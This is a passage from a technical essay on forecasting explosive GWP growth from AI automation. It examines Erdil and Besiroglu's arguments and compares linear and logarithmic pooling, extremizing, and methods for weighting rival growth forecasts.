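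Erdil and Besiroglu's first reply is that the people and equipment displaced by automation can move to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's formula for a one-off automation holds the work on those tasks fixed. If the displaced workers and equipment do move, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1−*m*). With σ still at 0.3, automating all cognitive work would then raise output by nearly 80% instead of less than 20%. The difference is much greater when few tasks remain. Automating 95% of tasks raises output 3.6-fold without the move and 72-fold with it. Average growth would exceed 30% a year if the 72-fold rise happened within about 16 years, whereas the 3.6-fold rise would have to happen within five. The reply is therefore strongest over long periods, when people have time to retrain. A displaced office worker could not immediately take up many of the remaining tasks that Jones and Tonetti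 have in mind, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building.

Their second reply is that weak links delay growth and then concentrate it. If tasks hold one another back, the last ones to be automated are the most valuable, because automating each one removes a remaining constraint. A steady pace of automation would then produce slow growth at first and very fast growth near the end. If growth were spread evenly instead, it could easily stay below the threshold. A 10,000-fold rise in output is only 12% a year over 80 years, or 26% a year over 40. Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years. The reply fails if the last tasks never become automatable.

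Land, energy and other physical inputs could also become bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu first estimate this risk from history. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since early farming, and one important new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped rising with output. A simple rule for estimating the chance of rare events then gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold again. They lower this estimate after looking at particular inputs. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and cities cover only 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Output could therefore grow about a hundredfold, which would take about 17 years at 30% a year, even without using these inputs more efficiently. Their final estimate for this objection is between 10% and 33%.

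### Measured inputs and assumed ones

The calculations above mix numbers that economists have measured with numbers that somebody had to choose.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | 42% in 2023 | National accounts |
| Returns to research, λ/(1−φ) | About one third | Measured for the United States, with human researchers |
| Returns to machines after full automation, *a* | 1, or less if some inputs are fixed | Argued from the idea of copying the whole economy |
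| Share of tasks already automated | 33% in 1950, 81% in 2023 | ChatGPT's estimates, collected by Jones and Tonetti |
| Elasticity between tasks, σ | 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti; 0.45 to 0.87 cited by Erdil and Besiroglu | Inferred mainly from data on capital and labour |
| Yearly improvement of people at their tasks | 0.5% | Jones and Tonetti's judgement |
| Share of tasks that machines can never do | 3% or none | Chosen to illustrate different futures |
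| Computing power needed to match a worker | 10^15 operations a second | An uncertain estimate for the human brain |

The model parameters with the most direct evidence come from an economy in which people do much of the work, so applying them to an automated economy is a further assumption. Returns to research, for example, might be higher or lower when the researchers are machines. Economists also trust semi-endogenous models partly because they fit the long record of output, the same record used to fit trends.

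Some of the chosen values have large effects on the results. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks in each industry machines already did in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". When they halve the resulting pace of automation, their estimate for private business of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. Changing σ from 0.3 to 0.5 instead raises it to 6.2. Their slow scenario, growth of 2.5% by 2075, is labelled a continuation of past patterns, but it depends on these values and is less firmly based on history than that label implies.

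### From a conditional forecast to an unconditional one

Besides the growth model's probability of explosive growth given AI that can do most human work, the overall probability needs two more numbers:

P(explosive growth) = P(AI) × P(explosive growth given AI) + (1 − P(AI)) × P(explosive growth without AI)

The combined forecast is a weighted average of two conditional forecasts, one for the case where sufficiently capable AI arrives in time and one for the case where it doesn't. The weights are P(AI), the probability that it arrives in time, and 1 − P(AI). The weight on the growth model's forecast therefore depends on beliefs about technology, while trust in the model's equations affects the probability of explosive growth given AI. A trend fit to the modern record can supply the forecast for the case without AI.

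The words "in time" matter because of the delays in the table of waiting times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 40% chance of arriving before 2050 and a 20% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100. Suppose also that the probability of explosive growth by 2100 is 60% after an early arrival, 20% after a late one and 1% without AI. The total probability is 24% + 4% + 0.4% = 28.4%. A forecaster who applied the 60% to every arrival before 2100 would get 36.4%.

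Published estimates do not always distinguish the probability of explosive growth given advanced AI from the joint probability of both. In the July 2024 version of their review, Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" given AI that can do most or all tasks, which on their scale means 33% to 66%. They consider anything under 20% unreasonably low. Their introduction gives about even odds to widespread automation and explosive growth together, and *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary from Epoch AI, the research institute where they worked, puts the odds at "slightly better than even". But the joint probability cannot exceed the conditional one. If the conditional probability is 50%, a joint probability of 50% requires such AI to be certain this century. Even at 66%, the joint figure requires a 76% chance of such AI. Their arguments support the conditional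 estimate, and they say that they do not make the case for the joint one.

The conditional estimate depends on how the objections combine. Erdil and Besiroglu give each of five objections a 10–33% chance of blocking explosive growth: regulation, fixed inputs, slow automation, the difficulty of making AI reliable, and faulty output statistics. They give each of four others, such as physical limits and people's preference for human service, a 1–10% chance. If the nine were independent, the midpoints of these ranges would give only a 24% chance that none of them blocks it. Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at a higher figure because they think the objections tend to hold or fail together. Several depend on σ being low, for instance, and very capable AI would help people get around more than one obstacle. This judgement about correlation accounts for a large part of their roughly even odds, though they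 support it with reasons and don't estimate the correlation.

Forecasts of AI progress also need care before they go into the formula. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could, on its own, keep AI progress accelerating: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. These are probabilities about AI progress, and weak links elsewhere in the economy could still keep output growth below 30%.

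Larger models make the calculation more complete, but they still require these probabilities. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links the computing power that goes into AI to the tasks that AI can automate, and those tasks to investment, research and output. It includes the costs of expanding investment quickly, which the small model ignores, and anyone can change its settings in an interactive version. Each choice of settings gives one growth path, so to produce a forecast the user must also say how likely each choice is.

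## Linear and logarithmic pooling

Suppose a growth model gives a 50% chance of explosive growth and a trend fit gives one in a million. With equal weights, the linear pool is 25% and the logarithmic pool is 0.1%. The results differ 250-fold, and growth forecasts often disagree by more than this. The better rule depends mostly on why the forecasts disagree.

### The formulas

Take a yes-or-no event, such as GWP growth passing 30% before 2100. One component gives it probability *p*₁ and has weight *w*; the other gives it *p*₂ and has weight 1 − *w*. The linear pool is

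*p* = *w* × *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *p*₂

The logarithmic pool works on odds, where *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*):

*o* = *o*₁^*w* × *o*₂^(1−*w*)

The pooled probability is then *o*/(1 + *o*). Each additional component adds a term to the linear pool's sum or a factor to the logarithmic pool's product. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the odds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted average, so many forecasters call the rule "averaging log odds".

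Both rules also work on whole distributions. Let *f*₁(*x*) and *f*₂(*x*) be the heights of the two probability curves at growth rate *x*. The linear pool is *w* × *f*₁(*x*) + (1 − *w*) × *f*₂(*x*), and the logarithmic pool is *c* × *f*₁(*x*)^*w* × *f*₂(*x*)^(1−*w*), where the constant *c* makes the total probability one. The variable can also be a date. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) gives the linear rule for the chance that an event has not yet happened by each date, and a forecaster could pool forecasts of when explosive growth will start in the same way.

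Suppose a trend fit gives a bell curve for peak growth centred on 2%, a growth model gives one centred on 30%, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. The two forecasts have equal weight.

| Forecast | Shape | Chance of growth between 11% and 21% | Chance of growth above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend fit | One hump at 2% | 3.6% | About 1 in 100 million |
| Growth model | One hump at 30% | 3.6% | 50% |
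| Linear pool | Two humps, at 2% and 30% | 3.6% | 25% |
| Logarithmic pool | One hump at 16% | 68% | 0.26% |

The logarithmic pool multiplies the curves, so it peaks where neither component is very low. That makes growth of around 16% the most likely outcome, although both components give it a low probability. Averaging the growth rates has the same fault.

In a logarithmic pool, the more confident component also has more influence than its nominal weight suggests. If the trend fit's standard deviation is 1 percentage point instead of 5, the pool's peak moves to 3.1%. The trend fit then has 96% of the effective weight in setting the peak, although its nominal weight is one half.

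Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of the one-hump result in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*. If every component is log-concave, which implies a single hump and thin tails, then the logarithmic pool is log-concave too, and no other pooling rule guarantees this.

For some problems, the pooled distribution should have a single hump. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, imagine two people who start with the same open mind about a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. The linear pool of their opinions has humps near 70% and 30%. The logarithmic pool has one hump at 50%, as would the opinion of someone who had seen all 200 tosses. But the logarithmic pool is as wide as if there had been only 100 tosses, so it understates the strength of the combined evidence.

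Two samples of flips from one coin are both noisy measurements of its bias, but growth forecasts of 2% and 30% follow from different assumptions about whether machines will replace labour. A forecast with two peaks therefore describes the situation better than one with a single peak.

### When one component is almost zero

The low-frequency models fitted to data since 1900 put explosive growth about 25 standard deviations above the mean. Under a bell curve, the chance of that is about 3 × 10^−138. Suppose that a forecaster gives such a model a small weight and gives the rest to a growth model whose probability is 50%:

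| Weight on the post-1900 model | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 49.95% | 42% |
| 1% | 49.5% | 4% |
| 2% | 49% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 45% | About 2 in 100 trillion |

A forecaster who is 99% confident in the growth model would probably not expect the remaining 1% to cut the forecast from 50% to 4%. With the same weights, the logarithmic pool would give 1.9% if explosive growth were 28 standard deviations from the mean instead of 25. Nobody can estimate a bell curve's tail accurately enough to tell those two cases apart, and the linear pool gives 49.5% in both.

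If one component gives an outcome zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too, however small that component's positive weight. Carvalho and colleagues list this among the rule's known limitations, because a single expert can rule out large parts of the range for the whole group. They suggest that the analyst can leave out an expert whose distribution is too narrow, which means overriding the formula by judgement.

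### Updating, categories and calibration

External Bayesianity is the main formal argument for the logarithmic pool. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if pooling the components and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating each component and then pooling. *Combining probability distributions* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof that the logarithmic pool has this property. Bayesian updating multiplies each component's curve by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence at each value of *x*. The logarithmic pool raises these likelihoods to powers that sum to one, so the pooled curve is multiplied by the likelihood exactly once.

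The toy case from the first section shows the difference. The trend fit had a weight of 0.8 and gave a 4% chance that growth would peak between 5% and 30%, and a 1% chance that it would peak higher. The growth model had a weight of 0.2 and gave each range a 30% chance. If growth then passes 5%, the chance of explosive growth becomes 20% under the trend fit and 50% under the growth model.

| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool with the old weights |
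|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.5% | 26% |
| Logarithmic | 24.8% | 24.8% |

The linear pool gives two answers because the second calculation keeps weights that the evidence should have changed. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, cite a theorem by Howard Raiffa by which each component's new weight should be proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to the evidence. The growth model gave a 60% chance of growth passing 5%, and the trend fit gave 5%. Multiplying by the old weights gives 0.2 × 60 = 12 for the growth model and 0.8 × 5 = 4 for the trend fit, so the growth model's weight rises from 20% to 12/16 = 75%. With the new weights, updating first also gives 42.5%.

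Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that a group should want external Bayesianity, since it prevents anyone from gaining weight by predicting well. The growth case supports them. If growth passed 5%, a forecaster should trust the growth model more, but the logarithmic pool's 24.8% is calculated with unchanged weights.

The linear pool has the formal advantage that splitting one category into several doesn't change the probabilities of the others. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If the categories are rain and no rain, the logarithmic pool gives a 50% chance of no rain. If rain is split into heavy and light, it gives 52%.

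Logarithmic pooling of growth forecasts also depends on the choice of categories. With equal weights in the toy case, pooling only "above 30%" and "not above 30%" gives explosive growth a probability of 6.2%, while pooling all three ranges gives 7.0%. The relative gap is much larger for the two bell curves, where pooling the whole curves gives 0.26% but pooling only the two probabilities of passing 30% gives 0.01%. A forecaster can avoid an arbitrary choice of categories by pooling complete curves, but many published growth forecasts consist of a single probability.

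No pooling rule has every attractive property. Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem that only linear pools both preserve any probability on which all the components agree and base the pooled probability of an event solely on the components' probabilities for that event. But linear pools are externally Bayesian only if one component gets all the weight.

The best-known objection to the linear pool is that pooling different calibrated forecasts produces an uncalibrated one. Forecasts are calibrated if, for instance, events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extend their earlier proof of this result. The pool is overdispersed, meaning its ranges are too wide and its probabilities for yes-or-no events are not extreme enough. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, add that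 no set of information about the outcome could justify such an average, even when each forecast in it is justified.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows why with an example. Two experts start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that lowers the probability to 25%. Each piece of evidence alone moves the odds from even to 3 to 1 against, so together they move the odds to 9 to 1 against. The correct combined probability is therefore 10%, but the linear pool gives 25%.

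However, the logarithmic pool also stays at 25%, so the result is not a reason to switch to it. It is not a reason to switch to averaging forecasts percentile by percentile either, a common method that Christensen and his co-authors used for their survey of economists. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three equally good forecasts. The linear pool has an expected variance of about 4.2 and the percentile average 3.5, while the actual squared error averages only 2.8.

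The theorem also assumes calibrated components. Gneiting and Ranjan think linear pooling often succeeds because real components are too narrow, and pooling corrects this by adding width. Growth forecasts may well have this fault, since Roodman's power law underestimated GWP several times in a row. But the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) warns that a linear pool becomes less confident as its components disagree more, and growth forecasts disagree widely. There are too few 80-year forecasts to find out which effect is larger.

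### The case for averaging odds, and the reply

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds, who have argued for it mostly on online forums, cite its external Bayesianity, its accuracy in practice, and how it treats extreme predictions. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and a well-informed insider gives it 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the insider had said 1 in 10,000, so the insider's extra confidence would be lost. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

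*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that averaging log odds can break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of the events A, B and C must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log odds gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. A commenter replied that one can rescale the three numbers to sum to one. But then the probability of A depends on whether anyone also asked about B and C, and asking about them can only raise it.

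A further objection in the essay matters more for growth forecasts. Log odds have no limits, so a single unreliable source can move their average by any amount, as with the post-1900 model above. Its effect on an average of probabilities is limited because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

Neither rule is reliable when the forecaster knows nothing about the sources. In another commenter's example, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is 1 in 100, which is far too high. The reply gives an example where the outlier is right. Nine people estimate a tiny chance that they will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. The tenth estimates a much higher chance, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. The estimates could be identical in both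 examples, so the forecaster needs background knowledge to decide whom to believe.

The evidence from real forecasts mostly favours averaging log odds. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Their rule, which averages the log odds and then pushes the result towards 0 or 1, beat several widely used alternatives. The forecasting website Metaculus provides a larger set of questions. This table gives the average penalty on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so lower is better:

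| Rule | Recent forecasts weighted more | All forecasts weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.370 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.380 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.392 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean is better in both columns. But the arithmetic mean with recency weights is better than the geometric mean without them, so on these questions the weights mattered more than the choice of mean.

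This evidence may apply only weakly to explosive growth. Each Metaculus question had dozens of forecasters or more, who could see the combined forecast and revise their own. The comparison also used only probabilities from 1% to 99%, so no single forecast could pull the geometric mean almost to zero, as a probability of 10^−138 can. The tests support the geometric mean for many informed people and moderate probabilities, but a growth forecaster usually has a few models, one of them nearly certain. Growth forecasters have not settled on one rule, and Erdil and Besiroglu use both in a single review.

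### Rival models and partial information

The essay's strongest argument for the linear pool applies when a forecaster has several models and believes that one of them is roughly right but does not know which. With two models, the probability of the event is *w* × *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *p*₂, where *w* is the probability that the first model is right and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the event under each model. This is the linear pool, and it follows from the rules of probability.

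In the opening example, one model gives the event a 50% probability and the other gives it one in a million. If each model is right half the time, the event happens in 25% of such cases. The linear pool, 25%, has an average log penalty of 0.56. The logarithmic pool, 0.1%, has an average penalty of 1.73, because the event happens 250 times as often as that forecast implies.

The result changes when the components are people who have each seen part of the evidence. One commenter simulated experts who follow the same stream of news about an event, each stopping at a random time. The expert who stopped last has the best forecast, but nobody knows who that is. Probabilities tend to become more extreme as news comes in, so extreme forecasts are more likely to be late ones. Averaging log odds gives extreme forecasts more influence than averaging probabilities does, and it performed better across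 a wide range of settings.

Supporters of the geometric mean largely accept this division. They recommend the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, such as different technical routes to advanced AI. The remaining question is which situation a growth forecaster is in.

A forecaster who is unsure whether the exponent *B* in the power law is zero should average the probabilities from the two versions of the model. The same applies to an economic model when the forecaster is unsure how easily one task can replace another. When two research teams estimate the same quantity, such as the returns to research, from separate data, the forecaster should first combine their evidence about that quantity and then run the growth model on the combined estimate.

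Expert opinions are harder to classify. Davidson's forecast and Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast each draw on both the long record of growth and the theory of automation, so they are neither rival models nor independent evidence. A geometric mean is reasonable for such all-things-considered judgements, provided that none gives a probability close to zero merely because of its method.

The weights in a linear pool are hard to interpret as each model's probability of being right, because every growth model is a simplification and perhaps none of them is right. That interpretation then requires a "none of these" component with its own probability of explosive growth. A trend fit and a growth model can also both be right, the trend fit without advanced AI and the growth model with it. In that case the weights depend on how likely advanced AI is to arrive in time.

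### Extremizing

Extremizing means moving a pooled probability further from some reference point, usually 50%. A common method is to multiply the pooled log odds by a number above one. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* attributes part of the need for extremizing to random error. A forecaster whose true estimate is 2% can err upwards by a lot but downwards by at most two percentage points, so errors push the average towards 50%. Medians do not have this problem, and averages of log odds arguably don't either.

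The more important reason to extremize is that forecasters know different things. If ten people start at 50% and each reaches 60% on independent evidence, someone with all the evidence would be about 98% sure. But if all ten read the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 60%. In Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

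*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) explains extremizing as a correction for double counting. Each expert's forecast partly reflects their shared prior probability, so an average counts that prior several times. When the experts also share later information, the correction shrinks, and sometimes the best pooled forecast is less extreme than the average. The paper notes that statistical models often share information because they pick up similar features of the data. Trend fits and growth models that rely on the same GWP record are an example.

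Lichtendahl and colleagues also measure extremity from the prior probability instead of 50%. If it rains on 10% of days in Phoenix, a 40% forecast is more extreme than a 30% one. The difference is very large for rare events. Suppose two forecasters start with a 1% chance of explosive growth, and each reaches 10% on independent evidence. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so the correct combined probability is 55%. Doubling the log odds of the 10% forecasts, which extremizes away from 50%, would give 1.2%.

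Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, study the worst case. They average the experts' estimates and move the average away from the prior by a constant factor, which approaches about 1.73 as the number of experts grows. Their guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that each extra expert adds less new information than the one before.

On Metaculus questions, the effect of extremizing depended on the factor. Multiplying the average log odds by 2.5 raised the penalty from 0.370 to 0.386. On a slightly later set of 899 questions, a factor of 1.55 lowered the penalty from 0.370 to 0.350. Moving forecasts away from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved "yes", rather than 50% lowered it further, to 0.340. But both 1.55 and 36% were estimated from the questions they were tested on, and there is no set of resolved questions about explosive growth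 from which to estimate either number.

Extremizing would be a mistake for rival models, because the linear pool already gives the right probability. It would also do little to correct the post-1900 model's overconfidence.

### Knowledge or artefact

A forecaster should trust a near-zero probability over a stranger's guess when the probability comes from a known mechanism that anyone can check, as a lottery ticket's odds do. The post-1900 model's near-zero probability comes instead from the form of its equation, which always returns growth to a fixed average.

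One test is to replace the bell curve with a distribution that the data can hardly distinguish from it, such as Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, which has a similar shape but fatter tails. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives an event 25 standard deviations above the mean a chance of about 1 in 74,000, instead of 3 × 10^−138. At a weight of 1%, it lowers the logarithmic pool from 50% to 47%, whereas the bell curve lowers it to 4%. A record of about 120 years is too short to show which tail is right, because an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would be absent from 99% of records that long.

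Forecasters who use the logarithmic pool can protect it by capping, which means setting a floor below which no component's probability may go. The floor then largely determines the answer. With equal weights on the capped trend fit and on a growth model at 50%, the results are:

| Floor for the trend fit | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 25.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25.0% | 1.0% |
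| 1 in 1,000 | 25.1% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 25.5% | 9.1% |

A principled floor for the model's probability of explosive growth is *q* × *r*, where *q* is the probability that the model's form is wrong and *r* is the probability of explosive growth if it is. If both are 10%, the floor is 1%. This calculation is a linear pool of the model as written and the possibility that it fails, so the logarithmic rule gives a usable answer here only after linear pooling has corrected one of its inputs.

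The linear pool needs no floor, but it handles a badly founded high probability as poorly as the logarithmic pool handles a badly founded low one. If a growth model has a weight of 20% and gives explosive growth a 30% probability, the pooled probability is at least 6%. Even if a forecaster learned of a physical limit that ruled out 30% growth, the pooled probability would stay at least 6% until the forecaster put that limit into the growth model or cut the model's weight.

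## Weights estimated from past data

The 20% weight in the last example was an assumption. Statisticians have several methods for calculating weights from past forecasts and outcomes, and these work well for quantities such as next quarter's output. Much less evidence is available for weighting forecasts of explosive growth, because trend fits and growth models have rarely given different forecasts of anything that has already happened.

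### Minimum-variance weights

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and got a lower mean squared error than either set had alone. Their method applies to point forecasts, which are single numbers without probabilities, and assumes that each forecast is right on average. Let the errors of two forecasts have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the first forecast has weight *w*, the variance of the combined error is

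*w*²σ₁² + (1−*w*)²σ₂² + 2*w*(1−*w*)ρσ₁σ₂

This is a U-shaped curve in *w*, and its lowest point is at

*w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose a trend fit and a growth model both forecast next year's GWP growth, and their errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 percentage points.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the trend fit | Weight on the growth model | Standard deviation of the combined error |
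|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 14% | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 124% | −24% | 0.98 |

The last row has a negative weight. When two forecasts usually miss in the same direction, the gap between them suggests which way the better one has missed, so the formula uses the worse forecast to correct it. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that weights fall outside the range from 0 to 1 once the correlation between the forecasts' errors exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, here 0.67. The errors of a trend fit and a growth model that rely on the same data could easily be more correlated than that.

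Correlations are hard to estimate from a short record, so Bates and Granger also suggested ignoring them and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its past mean squared error, which gives weights of 69% and 31% here. *Forecast combinations* reports that this simpler version did better in later tests with more series and more forecasts.

Estimating weights from past data is unsuited to forecasting explosive growth because it averages growth rates instead of probabilities. It also needs a record of each forecast's past errors, and no growth model has yet made a forecast for a fully automated economy that could be checked.

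### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging puts weights on whole probability distributions. The weight on model *k* is its posterior probability:

P(*M*ₖ | data) = P(data | *M*ₖ) × P(*M*ₖ) / Σⱼ P(data | *M*ⱼ) × P(*M*ⱼ)

P(*M*ₖ) is the prior probability of the model. P(data | *M*ₖ), the marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the parameter values the forecaster considered possible beforehand.

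A forecaster can also compute the marginal likelihood one observation at a time, by fitting the model to the data before each observation and taking the logarithm of the probability density it gives to that observation. This logarithm is the model's log score, and the log scores add up to the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, which multiplies the prior odds to give the posterior odds.

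Suppose that one of two models leads by 0.5 in log score every decade, which means that it gives each decade's actual growth 1.65 times the density that the other does. If the two start with equal probabilities, the weight on the leader grows as follows:

| Decades of data | Bayes factor | Weight on the leading model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 55 | 98% |
| 12 | 403 | 99.8% |
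| 24 | 163,000 | 99.9994% |

If one model has a modest but steady lead over the record since 1900, which is about twelve decades long, the other model gets almost no weight, even if both are wrong. This happens because Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the models on the list is true, so it treats evidence that a model is less wrong than its rivals as evidence that it is right. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) separates cases where the true model is on the list from cases where it is known not to be. In the latter, Bayesian model averaging eventually puts all the weight on the single model with the best expected log score. Growth forecasting is one of these cases, because none of its models is literally true.

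Geweke and Amisano give an example similar to the growth problem in *Prediction with Misspecified Models*. They forecast seven American economic series one quarter ahead, from 1966 to 2010, with three models of the kinds central banks use. One derives its equations from economic theory, one extrapolates from the recent past of the series, and one summarises many series by a few common factors. The factor model's log score was higher than the theory-based model's by an average of only 0.08 per quarter. Over 179 quarters that adds up to 14.3, so Bayesian model averaging gives the other two models a combined weight of less than one in a million. The factor model already had nearly all the weight by the early 1970s, and the extrapolating model had practically none from 1985 to 2007, when it predicted best.

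The weights also depend on the models' priors, even when the choice of prior hardly affects the forecasts. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter that is probably between −1 and 1 and whose prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Widening that standard deviation to 1,000 changes the model's predictions very little but divides its marginal likelihood by about 100. The exponent *B* in Roodman's power law has the same problem. Treating every value from −10 to 10 as equally likely, instead of every value from −1 to 1, cuts the power law's marginal likelihood about tenfold, which would reduce a Bayes factor of 403 in its favour to about 40.

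Listing a model twice doubles its share of the prior probability. A forecaster who includes the power law with three different starting dates therefore gives it three shares, unless they correct for the overlap.

### Stacking and optimal prediction pools

Stacking and optimal prediction pools choose all the weights together so that the combined forecast gets the best score. Stacking, in the version of Yao and colleagues, finds the weights that maximise

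(1/*n*) × Σᵢ log( Σₖ *w*ₖ × *p*(*y*ᵢ | *y*₋ᵢ, *M*ₖ) )

Here *p*(*y*ᵢ | *y*₋ᵢ, *M*ₖ) is the density that model *k* gives to observation *i* when fitted to all the other observations. *Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) uses the same formula but fits each model only to earlier data, as a real forecaster must. Both methods take the logarithm after mixing the models, so a model can receive weight for predicting well when the others predict badly, even if its own total score is poor.

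Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and eight candidate curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging settles on the curve at 3. Stacking keeps a mixture and predicts better, except with very few observations. Adding more copies of the curve at 4 makes Bayesian model averaging worse but does not affect stacking.

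Geweke and Amisano give an exact condition for keeping two models in a pool. Model 2 gets a positive weight only if the density it gave to each past observation, divided by the density model 1 gave to it, averages more than one over the record. The pool keeps both models if the inverse ratio also averages more than one.

This can be harsher than Bayesian model averaging. In the example where one model leads by 0.5 every decade, the ratio is always 0.61, so the average is also 0.61 and the other model gets a weight of exactly zero. If there were eleven such decades, the other model would get some weight only if its density for growth in the twelfth were at least 5.3 times the leader's.

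The macroeconomic paper shows how a weaker model can meet the condition. One model predicts well most of the time but assigns less than 0.1% probability to a range of outcomes that occurs 5% of the time. The other is much worse overall and puts a quarter of its probability on outcomes that almost never occur, but it covers the range the better model misses. After 100 observations, Bayesian model averaging gives the weaker model a weight of about 2 × 10^−17. The optimal pool gives it 9%, which closes nearly 90% of the gap in log score between the better model and the truth. A growth model that overstates the chance of explosive growth could deserve some weight for the same reason, if trend fits understate that chance.

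A model with a smaller weight can contribute more to a combined forecast than one with a larger weight. *Optimal Prediction Pools* combines six models of daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, over 7,324 trading days, and three of them get positive weights. Removing the model with the largest weight lowers the log score by 15.5 points, while removing the one with the smallest positive weight lowers it by 31.3.

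The optimal pool can even give a compromise model zero weight. In one of the paper's examples, a compromise model gives a density of 0.4 to each of two outcomes. Two specialised models each give 1.0 to a different one of these outcomes and 0.1 to the other. The compromise model has the best score of the three, but an equal mixture of the specialised models gives 0.55 to each outcome, so the optimal pool excludes the compromise model. In the same way, a growth model with moderate assumptions could lose all its weight to a pool of a very slow model and a very fast one.

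### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters have often found that a simple average does as well as estimated weights. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts based on single predictors were unstable and on average did worse than extrapolating output from its own past. Combinations often did better than that extrapolation, and the most successful, such as the mean, had weights that depended least on each forecast's recent accuracy. Economists call the strong performance of simple averages the forecast combination puzzle, because weights that use more information should improve the forecast.

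In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested several weighting methods on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few of them beat the plain average for GDP growth or unemployment. More did so for inflation, but after a correction for the number of methods tried, it was doubtful that the gains would last. Simple combinations also did well in the M4 competition, a large forecasting contest. One with equal weights came third for yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts.

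Equal weights also do well when the forecasts being combined are full probability distributions. In Geweke and Amisano's macroeconomic test, equal weights scored −5.803 per quarter (higher is better), almost the same as the −5.801 from the best possible weights, chosen with hindsight. The best single model scored −6.107. Combining theory with extrapolation therefore helped far more than finding the best weights. This is encouraging for forecasts that mix the two kinds of evidence, although the test only covered forecasts one quarter ahead.

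Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights from limited data. Claeskens and colleagues work out the cost. An estimated weight varies from sample to sample, and when it is independent of the forecasts this adds

var(*w*) × var(*y*₁ − *y*₂)

to the variance of the combination, where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two forecasts. If the weight depends on the same data as the forecasts, the combination can also become biased, even when neither forecast is.

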